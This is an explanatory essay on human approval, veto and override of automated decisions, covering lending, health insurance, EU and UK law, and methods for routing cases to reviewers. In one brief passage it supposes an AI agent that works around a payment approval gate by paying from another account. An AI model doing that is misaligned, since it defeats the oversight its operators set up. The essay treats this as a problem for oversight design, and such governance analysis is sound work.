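# Human approval, veto and override of AI decisions: how review gates work, how they fail, and when they can be removed

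## Three ways to put a person over an automated decision

A review gate is a point in an automated process where a person can approve, stop or change a computer system's decision. Lenders use them for credit decisions, hospitals for software that reads scans, and employers for programs that rank job applicants. Software companies now also build them into AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps and may edit files or make payments. This practice is generally called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" here means that somebody holds the job, with training and a place in the organisation. The paper measures the success of oversight by how much it reduces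 the likelihood and severity of harm.

The main designs differ in what happens to a decision while the person is looking at it, and in what happens when nobody looks.

### One loan application, three designs

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of $8,000. A statistical model uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay, then compares the estimate with a cut-off that the lender has chosen. Her estimate is below the cut-off, so the system decides to lend at 11 per cent interest.

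With a hard gate, an AI's decision on a loan application has no effect until a person approves it. The application goes into a queue, where a loan officer reads the AI's recommendation and then approves it, refuses it or changes the terms. The applicant waits until he does. If he is off sick and no colleague opens the file, the lender never makes the loan. That failure is safe for the lender, but an applicant who needs the money by Friday has in effect been refused without anyone deciding to refuse her.

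Under a soft gate, the decision takes effect unless a person stops it. The system approves the loan, notifies the officer and holds the payment for, say, four hours. If he doesn't veto the decision in that time, the lender pays. Some soft gates have no holding period, so the lender pays at once and the officer can override the decision afterwards by replacing it with another. He might cancel the loan while the contract still allows it, or grant one that the system refused last week.

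With monitoring, which is autonomy without sign-off, the system approves the loan and pays within seconds, and nobody has the task of reviewing her file. Staff instead watch aggregate results, such as approval rates, missed payments, complaints and gaps between groups of applicants. If missed payments climb, they can move the cut-off or switch the system off. If they don't step in, this applicant's loan is unaffected, but later applicants may be, because a fault can affect every decision made until someone notices it.

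Some firms already routinely lend without a person reviewing each case. Upstart, a marketplace that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. The figure covers loans, so it gives little information about refusals, and it doesn't show what checks the banks run themselves.

A single lender can also use all three designs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering them according to the stakes, so that a person approves each decision only when it exceeds a certain value or the customer is vulnerable. The $8,000 loan might then go through under monitoring, while a $60,000 loan would need an officer's approval.

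### The ten levels of automation

The standard vocabulary for these differences comes from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator and a computer might share control of remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They ranked the possible divisions of labour in ten levels. Most writers now quote the scale as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens worded it in 2000.

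At level 1 the operator works unaided. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4, but the person still carries out the action. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only on request, and at level 9 only when its program calls for a report. At level 10 it acts without involving the human.

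Level 5 is a hard gate and level 6 is a soft gate with a veto. Level 7 could be either of two designs, because the scale specifies when the person learns of the action but not what the person can do about it. It is a soft gate with an override if the notice reaches an officer who can reverse that particular loan, and monitoring if the notices only feed a weekly chart.

These distinctions are often called "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", phrases long used in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that argued for a ban on such weapons, says a human is in the loop if the robot can select targets and use force only on a human command, on the loop if an operator oversees the robot and can override it, and out of the loop if the robot needs no human input. The report counts an on-the-loop weapon as out of the loop in effect when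 supervision is very limited, a caution that also applies to lending. Some writers now also describe a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

| Design | Level | Usual phrase | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 5 | In the loop | The lender does not pay |
| Soft gate, veto beforehand | 6 | On the loop | The lender pays when the holding period ends |
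| Soft gate, override afterwards | 7 | On the loop | The payment already made stands |
| Monitoring | 7 and above | Over the loop, or out of it | The payment stands, and so does any fault in the system |

Shneiderman (2020) objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the scale, by running in a single line from human control to computer control, makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts human control and automation on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. A lending system might do nearly all the work on a file and still let the officer see its reasons, edit the terms and reverse the result easily. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. Shneiderman's objection is a reason not to treat the higher levels as goals, but it applies less to using levels 5 to 7 to describe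 who has to act before any money is paid out.

### What the designer has to choose

Whether the gate is hard or soft, someone has to decide which cases a person reviews. A lender might choose every loan, a random sample, those near the cut-off, or those above a certain amount. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out four degrees of human involvement for AI agents. A person can approve every action, approve only significant steps such as any payment, approve only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or just observe and possibly audit later. IMDA advises organisations to place approval checkpoints at high-stakes or irreversible actions.

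A reviewer's ability to catch errors also depends on what he sees and when. An officer who sees only a score can do little except agree. If he also has the applicant's bank statements, he may find that the model counted a one-off bonus as salary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists a remedy, which is to make the reviewer commit to a judgment before the recommendation appears. The officer must then assess the whole file himself, which removes much of the labour saving.

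The review window is the time a person has to examine a case before it lapses or takes effect. The timeout default determines whether the action goes ahead, lapses, or passes to someone else if nobody responds in that time. These two settings can turn one design into another. A lender that requires approval but automatically approves files after 48 hours without a response is running a soft gate, even if its policy calls it something else. A four-hour veto window that opens at 9 p.m. on a Saturday gives reviewers little chance to veto anything unless someone is working then.

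It also matters who may override the model and what burden overriding puts on them. If a junior officer needs a manager's signature to depart from the model but not to agree with it, the officer has a good reason to agree.

The designer only partly controls the last choice, because some actions are hard to undo. The lender can reopen a refused application the next morning, though the applicant may have gone elsewhere. It will struggle to recover money the borrower has already spent. An override after the fact therefore protects applicants from wrong refusals better than it protects the lender from wrong approvals.

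### The necessary link

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind which the scale passes over as one more increment. At level 5 the person is a necessary link: take the officer away and no decision comes out. At level 6 the decision comes out anyway, and the officer can only prevent it or alter it. Baum and Laux call the necessary link "constitutive" and compare it to a gate. The other role is "corrective", and they compare it to a switch. (A soft gate, in their terms, is a switch.)

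Their test is to ask what would happen if the person did nothing. If every loan needs an officer's sign-off, the officer is necessary to each approval, however routine signing has become. An officer who watches a veto queue makes no causal difference to a sound loan he lets pass, although he would have stopped a bad one. If he vetoes a loan, he is necessary to that rejection.

The test doesn't depend on how long the review takes. A reviewer who can correct an overnight batch before its release is in the same position as one who watches decisions live, because both can step in before anything takes effect. Someone who reads the logs a week later can improve only future decisions. Baum and Laux recognise a further corrective role for people who set limits in advance, such as a maximum loan, and revise them as results come in.

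Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. Being a necessary link in the decision is not enough, since an officer who must click "approve" on every file but reads none of them is formally in the loop without overseeing anything. His click delays the loans without sorting good ones from bad. A colleague who has only a veto, but has the time and documents to use it, may protect applicants better. The difference also matters legally, because European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement.

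Officers can end up in that position without being lazy. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. The reviewer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available. A hard gate ensures that the reviewer clicks, but it doesn't ensure that any of these conditions are met.

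### How reviewers go wrong, and how to count it

Rubber-stamping means approving cases without examining them, as when an officer clears forty files in ten minutes. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem among users of AI agents, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests for permission. They call this "approval fatigue". Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. An officer with this bias might open the payslip, see that it shows half the income the model recorded, and approve the loan anyway, assuming the model had used other information.

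Both habits leave a log full of approvals. IMDA recommends that organisations track override rates and response times. Response times may well reveal the forty files, but a low override rate is harder to interpret because an excellent model would also produce one.

Researchers can measure a reviewer's effect better when they know which decisions were right. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. If the model gets 100 of 1,000 loans wrong and the officer fixes 40, his catch rate is 40%. The wrong-override rate is the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If he does this to 45 of the other 900 loans, his wrong-override rate is 5%. The lender then ends up with 105 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if it had used the model alone.

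*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, treats such checking as a signal detection task. It calls the two quantities the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and combines them into a measure of how well the reviewer tells wrong from right:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(wrong-override rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. The officer above has a d′ of about 1.4. Suppose he becomes more suspicious but no better at telling good loans from bad, so his d′ stays the same. If he now catches 60 of the 100 errors, the formula implies that he will also wrongly overturn about 115 sound decisions, up from 45. His score would still improve on a test that counts only the errors he catches.

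People sometimes override a system that was right. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, attribute this to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in one's own ability. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive or truthful with the help of a model's prediction. The better model tested was right 90% of the time on its own, but the people it advised were right 76% of the time. People are poor at spotting lies unaided, so the loss in accuracy may not be the same size for an experienced loan officer.

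### Four positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about which design to use. Some think a person should approve any decision with serious consequences before it takes effect. Others would let the system act at once or after a short delay, provided that people have a real ability to veto or override it. A third group would drop the sign-off wherever the system does better without it, and have people monitor the aggregate results. A fourth thinks no design should rely on individual reviewers. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) comes close to this last position, arguing that general-purpose AI delivers its promised savings only to the extent that people stop checking its work.

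## The case for requiring human approval first

The case for requiring human approval before serious decisions take effect rests mainly on what an institution owes the person whose case it is deciding. Before a bank refuses a customer a loan, or an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's operation, somebody should have considered the case and been free to decide it the other way. Supporters of this view need not think that people decide better than software. They also want a person who can answer for the decision, and they point out that some harms can only be prevented beforehand.

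### The right to a human decision

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, and barred public authorities and companies from relying on such a profile alone. A European directive of 1995 extended a version of the second rule to the other member states. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop*, Meg Leta Jones (2017) argues that European lawmakers wanted to protect the dignity of the person whose data the machine processed, while American law tended to promote full automation as fair and objective.

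Dignity has a practical side. Suppose the woman who applied for the $8,000 loan missed three payments two years ago because she was in hospital. The lender's model has a field for missed payments but not for hospital stays. An officer can read her letter and decide whether her illness matters. He may still refuse her, but he will have considered the fact she thought most important.

This argument was stronger when credit models handled only short lists of numbers. A language model can read her letter too, perhaps more thoroughly than an officer with forty files to clear. Supporters therefore need a reason that holds even if the machine does the job well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. Unlike a machine, a judge or juror could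 one day be the defendant. Their argument fits criminal courts best. It is harder to see why the fairness of a refused loan should depend on whether the officer might one day need to borrow.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that if a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold either of them responsible. A hard gate makes someone answerable because a named person is the necessary link, in Baum and Laux's sense, and there is no decision until that person makes it. Under a soft gate, if the veto window closes before anyone reviews a case, no one has made that decision.

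When a lender requires human approval, it adds a person who can explain why an applicant got a particular answer. Approval does less to settle who pays for a mistake, because the company may well be liable for its systems whoever signs. This arrangement works only if the reviewer had a fair chance of seeing the mistake, since otherwise the lender has only found someone to blame.

### Harm that an override cannot repair

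The argument from irreversible harm is the one that bears most directly on timing, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Let p be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and L the loss when a wrong decision takes effect. Let r be the part of that loss which a later override can recover. A reviewer who acts beforehand prevents an average loss of p × c × L per case, and one who acts afterwards recovers p × c × r × L. If the reviewer is equally good at both times, the hard gate is worth having when the difference exceeds d, the average cost of making a case wait:

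p × c × (1 − r) × L > d

The lender in the previous section had 10% of decisions wrong and a catch rate of 40%. A wrongly refused applicant can usually get her loan the next morning, so r might be 0.9, and the hard gate's advantage is 0.4% of the loss per case. For an operation on the wrong patient, r is close to zero. With the same error and catch rates, the advantage rises to about 4% of the loss, and the loss itself is far larger.

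However, waiting can also do harm. A patient who needs a scan this week may suffer as badly from a slow approval as from a wrong refusal, and the lost time cannot be recovered. The formula therefore supports hard gates more strongly for particular actions, such as refusing treatment, than for everything a hospital or insurer does.

### Aziz Huq's criticism

The best-known critic of the right to a human decision is Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for it: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not reasoned or individualized enough, and the harm these decisions may do to third parties. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right.

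Accuracy does not support a right to a human decision where the machine makes fewer mistakes, because a human is then less likely to decide correctly. The other grounds face the objection that human officials often fall short of the same standard. They generalise from types of case, and the reasons they write down may not be the ones they acted on.

Huq would keep machines out of areas where prediction doesn't work well. Elsewhere he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which he means to cover due process, privacy and equality too. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match what happens. For example, if it gives a group of applicants a 20% chance of default, about 20% of them default.

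A supporter of human decisions can reply that calibration describes a group. Suppose a credit agency has confused one applicant's file with that of someone with the same name who went bankrupt. The model can be almost perfectly calibrated across 10,000 applicants and still be wrong about her, and she needs somebody to look at her file. She can't check the calibration herself, since that takes thousands of outcomes and access to the model, but she can ask for a human decision without either. Huq could answer that a well-run system would have a way to correct such errors, possibly an automated one. But the applicant would still depend on the institution to have foreseen her kind of error.

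The reply shows that calibration can't fully replace human review, but not that approval must come before the decision. If the lender can reopen the application next week, a right to appeal to a person afterwards would serve the misfiled applicant nearly as well. To justify requiring approval first, supporters need either the argument about irreversible harm or the view that making her appeal already wrongs her. Some hold the second view, because many people never appeal and the burden of appealing falls on the person with the least information.

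### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The main European law on the subject is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's examples of such decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

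Article 22 lets an organisation automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore requires a human to be involved before the decision is made, except in these three cases, where it often requires only a soft gate with an override afterwards.

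On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument that a credit agency only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision. Lenders and credit agencies had long used this argument to keep many scores out of Article 22. In this case, a lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. The applicant asked what the score was based on. SCHUFA supplied the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and maintained that its customers made the decision.

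The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that applicants could otherwise get an explanation from neither the lender, which would lack the information, nor the agency, which would have it but make no decision. The ruling also settled an old dispute by treating Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it.

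Article 22 therefore still applies if the officer at the end of the chain nearly always follows the number. The Court didn't set a percentage for "strongly", so national courts have to judge it on the facts. In a later case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract at €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

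### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also objected to a new reading of the contract exception, under which automation could count as "necessary" for a contract even where a person could make the same decision.

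The member states have resisted the first change and kept much of the second. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise among them that had dropped the weakening of Article 22. On 17 April, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, set out a revised version in a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). According to this note, the compromise preserves the prohibition, while a recital eases the contract test. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation. The compromise text of 21 May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also eases the test in a recital. Under recital 38, an organisation isn't barred from automating a decision just because a human could take it, but if several automated methods work equally well, it should use the least intrusive one.

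That recital could make it easier for a lender to rely on the contract exception. If the lender did so, the loan applicant would have a right to human intervention after the refusal instead of a human decision before it.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's account of that position, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22, so the May text remains the better guide to the member states' thinking on it. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft published in June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft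 report* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament should settle its position in February, after which negotiations between the institutions can begin. The 2018 wording of Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that score borrowers or rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

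For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, though writers often cite it as if it did. A lender could satisfy Article 14 with a well-run soft gate and still have to meet Article 22 of the GDPR separately.

The exception is remote biometric identification, as when a camera system compares a face in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If two checkers each catch 60% of false matches and work independently, together they will miss 16%, but if the second simply agrees with the first, they will miss 40%, the same as one person working alone.

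EU or national lawmakers can waive even this two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rule also doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who he says he is, such as passport gates.

Organisations don't have to comply with any of this yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amending regulation, says the official reason was a lack of technical standards and of designated bodies to assess compliance. The guide lists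 eleven changes to the Act, none of which rewrites Article 14.

According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 comes under these duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs a scoring model in 2027 and doesn't substantially modify it could therefore use it for years without any duty to its applicants under Article 14.

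### The UK's draft test of meaningful involvement

Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 describes in detail what a reviewer has to do. The most detailed recent attempt to do so comes from Britain. A 2025 Act there now allows most significant decisions to be automated with safeguards, but the British test still determines which decisions trigger those safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

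In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects a reviewer to assess the decision before the organisation applies it to the person, while the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer needs the authority and discretion to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The reviewer must also take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

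The reviewer should meet these criteria in every person's case. Ad hoc spot checks don't meet this requirement because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. A lender that has an officer read a random 5% of refusals may learn a lot about its model, but in the ICO's view it has still made the other 95% of those decisions by machine.

The ICO counts human involvement as meaningful when an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. It doesn't count it as meaningful when a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either.

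Of the designs in the previous section, an override after the decision takes effect fails the test because it comes too late. A veto beforehand could pass, but only if someone assesses each case during the review window. A case that takes effect because the window ran out would fail. A hard gate meets the timing requirement but can still fail every other part of the test.

The guidance isn't final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps. The draft is a good indication of what the ICO will expect of organisations, but the details could change.

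### A gate for refusals, and an agent that must stop

California's review gate is narrower. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), passed amid reports of insurers refusing claims in bulk, has applied to health insurers since 1 January 2025. Insurers may use AI to help review requests for treatment, but not to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, can make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

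SB 1120 leaves room for software to approve a request on its own, which fits the arithmetic above quite well. A mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can harm the patient's health, and a hard gate on approvals would delay care that nobody disputes. The law also names the qualification a reviewer must hold, which the European rules mostly leave to the organisation. A court can more easily establish whether a reviewer held a medical licence than whether he had "competence".

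An approval gate is of little use if an AI agent can go around it. An agent that needs approval for a payment might look for another account to pay from. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

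This applies the hard-gate position to the machine's own priorities, so the work stays undone unless it is approved. But the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave and doesn't show that they will. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it was published, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### When the signature is not a review

One objection to all these rules is that a law can require a person to approve a decision but can't make them consider it carefully. The European Commission recognized this problem in 1992, when it explained its proposal for the first European rules, which became the 1995 directive. It warned that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and give up responsibility for the decision.

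Legally, a token approval doesn't count as human review. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their part to be much more than symbolic. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

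This is a good answer to the charge that a click satisfies the law, but it is less reassuring about cases that never reach a court. The ICO (2026), in a draft impact assessment of its guidance, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. That is slightly overstated, because Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint someone suitable, though it lets the organisation judge who is suitable. McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors, hired specifically to exercise human judgment in grading AI answers for OpenAI, lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

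A lender can tell from its logs that a loan officer opened the bank statements and spent six minutes on the file, but not whether he would have overruled the model if the statements had contradicted it. To learn that, the lender would need to know his catch rate, the share of the model's errors that he catches.

A supporter of hard gates can accept all of this and still argue that the remedy for unread files is more reviewers or fewer decisions, and that removing the gate would only make the neglect official policy. That position is consistent, and it seems reasonable for deportations or refusals of surgery. It also limits the whole institution to the pace of its reviewers. An officer who spends fifteen minutes on each file can review about thirty a day, so a lender with 3,000 applications a day would need about a hundred officers. The lender would then have a strong reason to ask how many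 of those decisions are serious and irreversible enough to need an officer's approval.

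## The case for letting the system act subject to a veto or override

Suppose the lender with 3,000 applications a day can afford ten loan officers instead of a hundred. The officers could spend about ninety seconds on every file, or they could spend fifteen minutes on each of 300 files and let the other 2,700 decisions take effect without review. People who favour soft gates would choose the second option, because they think a reviewer's attention is scarce and should go to the cases where it is likely to improve the outcome, while the rest go ahead and can still be corrected.

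Letting the system act subject to a veto doesn't require much faith in the software. If the model is right nine times out of ten and an officer must approve every file before a decision takes effect, officers spend most of the day agreeing with the model while 2,700 people wait for decisions that were already correct. But the lender needs a way to tell in advance which files an officer should review, and someone must be able to undo the mistakes that get through.

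### Sorting by what could go wrong

The simplest way to sort decisions is by the action alone. The lender asks how much a mistake would cost (L in the previous section) and how much of that it could recover later (r). Small loans might go out after a four-hour veto window, refusals might take effect at once with a right of appeal, and anything over $50,000 might wait for an officer's approval. A health insurer would have reason to treat refusals more strictly, as California does.

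AI agents need this kind of sorting even more than loan models do, since one task can involve a hundred small actions. In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA launched a framework to guide all organisations that deploy agents there, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The trade site FutureCIO reports that IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, then define the checkpoints where a person must approve. An agent that books business travel could compare flights and fill in forms alone, then stop before paying. If it can't access the company's card until someone approves, the checkpoint still works when the agent misjudges what counts as a payment.

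According to Fintech News Singapore, IMDA also warns that users may over-trust a system that has performed reliably. That is a reason to have few checkpoints, because someone who approves three payments a day will probably read them more carefully than someone who approves three hundred steps.

### Chow's rule for handing over a case

Two loans of the same size can still differ in how sure the model is about them. C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for such cases while studying machines that read printed characters, and set it out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine could decline to name a character it was unsure of, which researchers now call the reject option. Let q be the chance that the machine's best answer is wrong, L the cost of a wrong answer and h the cost of handing the case over. The machine should hand it over when:

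q > h / L

If a loan officer's fifteen-minute review of a file costs $15 and a wrong decision costs $300, the officer should review every file with more than a 5% chance of error.

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on each handover, which is fair enough for a smudged letter that any clerk can read. A loan officer makes mistakes of his own. If his catch rate is c and his wrong-override rate is w, his review is worth its cost only when:

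L × [q × c − (1 − q) × w] > h

The officer in the first section caught 40% of errors and wrongly overturned 5% of sound decisions, which raises the threshold from 5% to about 22%. Even ignoring the cost of his time, his review would on average do more harm than good on any decision with less than an 11% chance of being wrong.

### One day at the lender

Suppose the model gets 300 of the day's 3,000 decisions wrong and its stated confidence is accurate. The table shows the result if officers with those same rates reviewed every file in each band.

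| Model's confidence | Files | Wrong decisions | Errors fixed | Sound decisions spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 2,400 | 120 | 48 | 114 | −66 |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 60 | 24 | 12 | +12 |
| Under 70% | 300 | 120 | 48 | 9 | +39 |

Ten officers can properly review 300 files a day. If they review the 300 files where the model's confidence is lowest, the number of wrong decisions falls from 300 to 261. If they choose 300 files at random, they correct about 12 wrong decisions but reverse about 13 right ones, so the lender gains nothing from paying for the review. A hundred officers reviewing every file would leave 315 wrong decisions, which is worse than the model alone. Adding ten officers to review the middle band would reduce the total to 249, but they would cost $4,500 a day and save $3,600.

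The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that officers do equally well in every band. Files with less certain model predictions may also be harder for officers to judge. If the officers caught only 25% of the errors in the least certain band and wrongly overturned 15% of the correct decisions, they would fix 30 errors and introduce 27, and most of the benefit would be gone.

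Confidence routing also misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. An applicant whose credit file contains a namesake's bankruptcy is likely to be in the top band, because a recorded bankruptcy produces a high confidence score, so her case won't go to an officer. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, so a lender that routes by confidence needs another way to find these errors, such as a random sample or an appeal.

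### Learning to defer

The remedy for the first weakness is to estimate the reviewer's accuracy on each case as well as the model's. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, and early papers on it include Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The designer collects past cases with the model's answer, the officer's answer and the right answer, then trains a system to predict whether the model or the officer is more likely to be right on a new case. Officers might do much better than the model on self-employed applicants, whose income is irregular, and no better on people with almost no credit history. The lender would then send the self-employed applicants to officers and automate decisions on the others, even if the model's confidence is equally low for both groups.

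Without a limit, such a rule may send far too many files to the best officer. To prevent this, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, a 2024 paper by Alves and colleagues, divides the cases into batches, such as a day's work, and caps the number each expert can take from each batch. The length of the period matters, because a monthly limit of 600 files would still allow an officer to receive 200 in one day.

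When officers' workloads are capped, the officer most likely to catch an error in a file may not be the one who should review it. Suppose a senior officer would catch an error in a business loan 60% of the time and in a personal loan 50% of the time, while a junior officer would catch one in a business loan 55% of the time and in a personal loan 10% of the time. Each has time for one more file, and there is one loan of each type left, both with an error. If the senior officer reviews the business loan and the junior officer reviews the personal loan, they catch 0.7 errors on average. If they swap, they catch 1.05.

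Most of these methods learn their rule from a fixed set of past cases, although officers improve, tire and leave. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead learns what each person or model is good at as cases arrive, and keeps each within a long-run workload limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also lets the penalty for handing over a case vary with how busy the experts are. That makes sense for the lender, but an officer might then see a doubtful file at nine in the morning and not see an identical one at four, and the second applicant could fairly object.

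### The veto window and its default

A reviewer can veto only the decisions he looks at before the veto window closes. The share of errors he catches is therefore the chance that he opens a file in time multiplied by the chance that he then spots the mistake. A reviewer who spots 40% of the errors in the files he opens, but opens only half the files in time, catches 20% of all errors.

The timeout default settles what happens to the other half. Let A be the loss from a wrong action that nobody can later recover, and B the loss from blocking a right one. Letting the action go ahead is the better default when:

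q × A < (1 − q) × B

Suppose a bad loan costs the lender $5,000 and failing to make a good loan costs $500. If a loan has a 5% chance of being bad, making it costs $250 on average and dropping it costs $475. At 10%, the figures are $500 and $450, so dropping it is slightly cheaper. These figures leave out the applicant's loss from not getting the money, which would favour making the loan.

A system should act without waiting for a reviewer when delay would cause most of the harm and a mistaken action can be reversed. A bank that suspects fraud can freeze a card at once and unfreeze it an hour later, although in that hour a customer may be stranded at a petrol station, unable to pay. The system should drop the action if no reviewer responds when the action could do permanent harm and waiting would do little. For example, if an AI agent proposes to delete a customer's records and nobody replies,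 it should keep them.

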